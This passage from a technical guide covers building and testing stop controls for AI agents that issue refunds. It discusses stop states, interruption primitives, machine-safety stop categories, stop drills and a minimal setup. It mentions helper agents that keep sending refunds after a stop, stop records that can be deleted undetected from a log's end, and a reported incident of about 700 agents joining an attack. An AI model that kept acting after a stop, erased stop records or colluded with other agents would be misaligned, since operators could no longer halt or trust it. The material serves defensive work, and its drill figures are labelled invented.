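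For the hung refund, the state becomes "stopping" at 14:06:00. The local processes are gone five seconds later, but the payment service still has the request. At 14:06:30 the deadline passes and the state becomes "stop unconfirmed". At 14:20 a colleague checks the payment service's records and finds that it rejected the request, and the state becomes "stopped".

A screen that showed "stopped" at 14:06:00 could lead the operator to stop worrying too early. In the €480 case, the message "Stopping: one refund still in the payment queue" might have let the operator withdraw the job in time.

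Other programs also act on the state. A scheduler that reads "stopped" may start a replacement run while the old refund is still pending, so the customer could get two refunds. The monitor may also clear its alarm. If the shop measures stop latency up to the moment the screen changes, it will record nearly zero for a stop that took a minute.

Operators will start to ignore the "stop unconfirmed" warning if they see it too often. The supervisor can show it less often by not counting harmless leftover operations, such as an order lookup whose result nobody will read.

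### Joshi's rule for a stop

Joshi's paper contains 30 "decision cards" for people who build runtimes. Each card gives a rule and a way to test it. Card S2, "A stop that is true everywhere", has five clauses. Joshi then checked Crewroom against the cards. This check included the three runs in which a command kept going after Ctrl-C.

| What must hold after a stop | Joshi's label | Result in the Ctrl-C runs |
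|---|---|---|
| No tool starts and the runtime sends no new model request | Tested | No new model request followed |
| The runtime withdraws open approval requests | Tested | Not covered, since this mode has none |
| Helpers stop and say who stopped them | Tested | Not covered |
| The model later hears only what is true | Open | False |
| The process runs its closing hooks and exits with the right code | Open | False |

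"Tested" means the clause had passed a test in Crewroom when Joshi recorded the evidence. "Open" means the clause is unresolved or Joshi found it false. One false clause fails the whole item, so Crewroom failed card S2. Across the full checklist, it met 11 items and failed 14, and five were not tested. Joshi scored their own program without a second reviewer, but a builder has little reason to invent failures in it.

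Checking for a stop only once per step, the lower-overhead of the card's two options, conflicts with the first clause. A runtime could appear to comply by treating the stop as "accepted" only when the loop reads it, but refunds could still go out before then. The latency limit should therefore start when the operator presses the button.

If each check takes a millisecond, the stricter option adds only a twentieth of a second to a run with 50 tool calls. I see no good reason to choose the less strict option for an agent that can move money.

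Joshi also recommends sending the model a different message depending on whether a call did not run, did not finish or was stopped by another agent. Otherwise, a runtime that withdraws an approval request during a stop may report it to the model as denied by a person. If the shop later resumed the conversation, the agent could treat a correct €48 refund as rejected by the team leader.

None of the five clauses requires running tools to end. The card makes killing them optional and allows background work to continue if the model is informed of it. Its suggested test does check for leftover processes. That check is needed because in 15 of 88 Crewroom runs, processes that tools had started were still running one second after the runtime exited. The card also has no clause on effects at outside services, so the €480 payment could still go through on a runtime that meets all five clauses.

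Joshi recommends testing a stop at six moments: before a model request, during a reply, during an open approval request, during a slow hook, during a tool call and while waiting to retry. The approval and slow-hook tests should run 30 times each because some failures depend on timing. One of Crewroom's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi did not find the cause.

### Six ways to interrupt an agent

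*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a wider set of controls. A central policy program checks the agent's work at seven points, from forming a plan to recording the result. At each point, it can let the work continue or use one of six "interruption primitives", though a few combinations of point and primitive aren't available.

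| Primitive | What happens to the run | What the runtime must support |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | It waits until a condition holds or a time limit passes | Saving the run's state and resuming from it |
| Escalate | It waits for a person or a more authorized agent to decide | A store of pending approvals that sends out requests and accepts answers |
| Narrow | It continues with fewer permissions | Changing permissions during a run, in every system that enforces them |
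| Modify | It continues with a changed plan, query, argument or response | Replacing the proposed action before the agent carries it out |
| Defer | It waits for something else to finish, such as a security check | Watching for that event and waking the run |
| Rollback | It returns to an earlier checkpoint | Checkpoints, and a compensating action for each effect |

Several of these would help the shop before it needs to stop the agent completely. For example, "narrow" could block new refunds and leave the agent its other tools.

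However, none of the six can stop a tool that is already running. Like a gating hook, they take effect only at fixed points, and the refund hung between two of those points. Tallam argues that the six cover every decision such a system needs, while conceding that the argument is not a formal proof. They do seem to cover most decisions about what an agent may do next, but a runtime still needs cancel and kill to stop an action already in progress.

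Rollback requires the most from the runtime, as Tallam acknowledges. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and an agent that takes irreversible actions may not have one.

Tallam tested only part of the proposal. The test program contained the policy logic but simulated the agent and the systems that would enforce the policy's decisions. It calculated permissions correctly for 5,000 random chains of delegation and took about 5 to 15 microseconds per decision on average. The policy check would therefore add almost no delay, but the test didn't show how long a real agent takes to pause or whether a rollback works.

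The design also depends on which checks the runtime allows. According to Tallam, every runtime allows a check just before a tool call, but few allow one when the agent forms its plan.

In Tallam's tests, the program kept its log as a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so deleting an entry normally leaves a visible break. About 12% of deletions went undetected, all at the end of the log, where no later entry existed to reveal the gap. A stop record is often the last entry in a run's log, so it is unusually easy to remove unnoticed. Regularly storing a separate record of the newest entry fixed the problem in all 2,000 trials.

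### What machine safety standards add

Factories have used stop buttons for much longer than software companies have, and international standards specify how the buttons must work. IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | On a machine | Closest match for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power to the moving parts immediately | Close the gate to new effects and kill the run |
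| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut the power | Cancel the run, then kill whatever is left |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on | Pause the run |

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1. The emergency stop must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions. Once pressed, it stays in effect until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not start the machine by itself. Under the standard, the emergency stop must supplement guards and other protection, not replace them.

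Most of these rules carry over well to agents. The stop record works like the latch on an emergency button, and `allow_restart` works like the reset, since it permits a new run without starting one. Excluding category 2 also makes sense, because a paused run keeps its credentials and a stray "resume" could set it going again. The shop still needs to check the price before each refund, even with a Stop button.

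Machine designers also choose the stop category in advance, based on each machine's risks. The shop should do the same for each agent. A refund agent might get five seconds to finish its current call, while an agent that deletes records might get none.

The comparison fails because an agent has no single power supply to cut. Without power, a motor can't drive the machine, whoever gave the last command, but an agent's work may continue on computers that belong to a courier or a payment service. The nearest equivalent combines an admission gate, network rules and credentials that the shop can revoke, but none of these stops work that another company has already accepted. A machine operator can also usually see the blade stop turning, while the shop can't see whether a payment queue is about to pay.

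Cutting the power can be dangerous even in a factory. A raised load may fall if no brake holds it, which is one reason to prefer a controlled stop. Similarly, if someone kills an agent halfway through moving the shop's orders to a new database, some orders may be missing from both. Nobody can undo a half-finished cut in metal, but a developer can often put a change like this in a transaction, which either completes or leaves no trace.

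### A stop drill

The stand-down drill described in Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* tests all these parts together. The organization tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer access any systems. The article recommends testing agents as a team, because in July about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

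The article also says organizations should give agents no system access until they are sure the agents will obey a stop order. No drill can provide that certainty, because it covers only the situations someone thought to test. A more practical rule would be to give an agent access only to tools the drill has covered.

The shop can run the drill on a copy of its systems, with a dummy payment service that records the time of every payment. It needs at least three targets:

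- A hung tool. The dummy service accepts a refund, stays silent for ten minutes and then pays.
- A busy loop. A tool issues €1 refunds as fast as it can and never checks for a cancel.
- A group of agents. A main agent has one helper on its own server and another on a second server, plus a scheduled restart.

For each target, the team would:

1. start the work and wait until it is hung, looping or spread across the servers;
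2. press the same Stop button that the operator would use;
3. record when the receipt arrives, when the last payment lands and when the screen first shows "stopped";
4. keep watching for longer than the longest delay in the system;
5. restart the servers and queues, and check that nothing comes back;
6. compare the final report with the dummy service's records.

The fourth step is easy to end too early. If the payment queue empties every two minutes but access tokens last an hour, a ten-minute watch could miss a helper that resumes after half an hour with a still-valid token.

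These invented results show why the drill should measure latency and late effects separately:

| Target | Last payment after pressing Stop | What the screen showed | Late effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hung tool | 600 seconds | "Stop unconfirmed" until the payment landed | 0 |
| Busy loop | 0.4 seconds | "Stopped" after 7 seconds | 0 |
| Group of agents | 170 seconds | "Stopped" after 9 seconds | 3 |

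The shop should fix the registry first. The helper on the second server was missing from it, so the supervisor declared the run stopped while the helper sent three more refunds. That makes the group's result worse than the hung tool's, even though the group's last payment came sooner. The hung tool has the longest latency, but the operator's screen was accurate throughout, and the operator had ten minutes to call the payment service.

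A separate program, which Lu calls an independent verifier, should check the outcome, because a supervisor that checks its own work might repeat its mistake. The verifier looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access, and the software being checked must not be able to change the verifier's criteria. In a real emergency, the verifier should run after the shutdown to avoid delaying it. Lu also recommends repeating the check whenever the relevant configuration changes, which for the shop would include each update of its agent framework.

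The team also has to check that the drill can fail. Joshi planted small mistakes in a throwaway copy of Crewroom to see whether its tests would fail. The shop could likewise remove the kill step from its supervisor and repeat the hung-tool drill. If the drill still passes, it isn't testing the kill.

The operator needs practice too. The shop could plant bad approval requests, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. It could also start a fault in the test copy without warning and time how long the operator takes to find the right run and press Stop.

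### A minimum version for a small team

A team with one server and a few agents can cover most of the list with one container per run, one database table and three short programs. The table lists each run's task, owner, container and state, and any stop record for the task.

- The start script refuses any task that has a stop record. It also gives each run a maximum lifespan, such as 30 minutes, and leaves automatic container restarts off.
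- The stop script writes the stop record, asks the container to stop, kills it after five seconds and checks that it has gone. It then lists every payment without a confirmed outcome.
- The payment program holds the only copy of the payment key. It checks for a stop record before each payment and logs the attempt before sending it.

I would build the payment program first, which is a very small admission gate. Once the stop record exists, the agent can't send another payment, even if the stop script fails to kill its container. This works only if the agent has no access to the table, the payment key or Docker.

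Such a team can do without a pause command at first. It can also avoid the hardest part of propagation by not allowing helpers on other machines. If only two people can log in to the server, that login can serve as authentication for both scripts. Running the stop script twice should be harmless, because by the second run the record is already written and the container is already gone.

The hung-tool drill is still worth running before launch and after every framework update. The team can't set a deadline for the payment company, so the stop script should print the company's emergency number next to every payment it lists as unknown.
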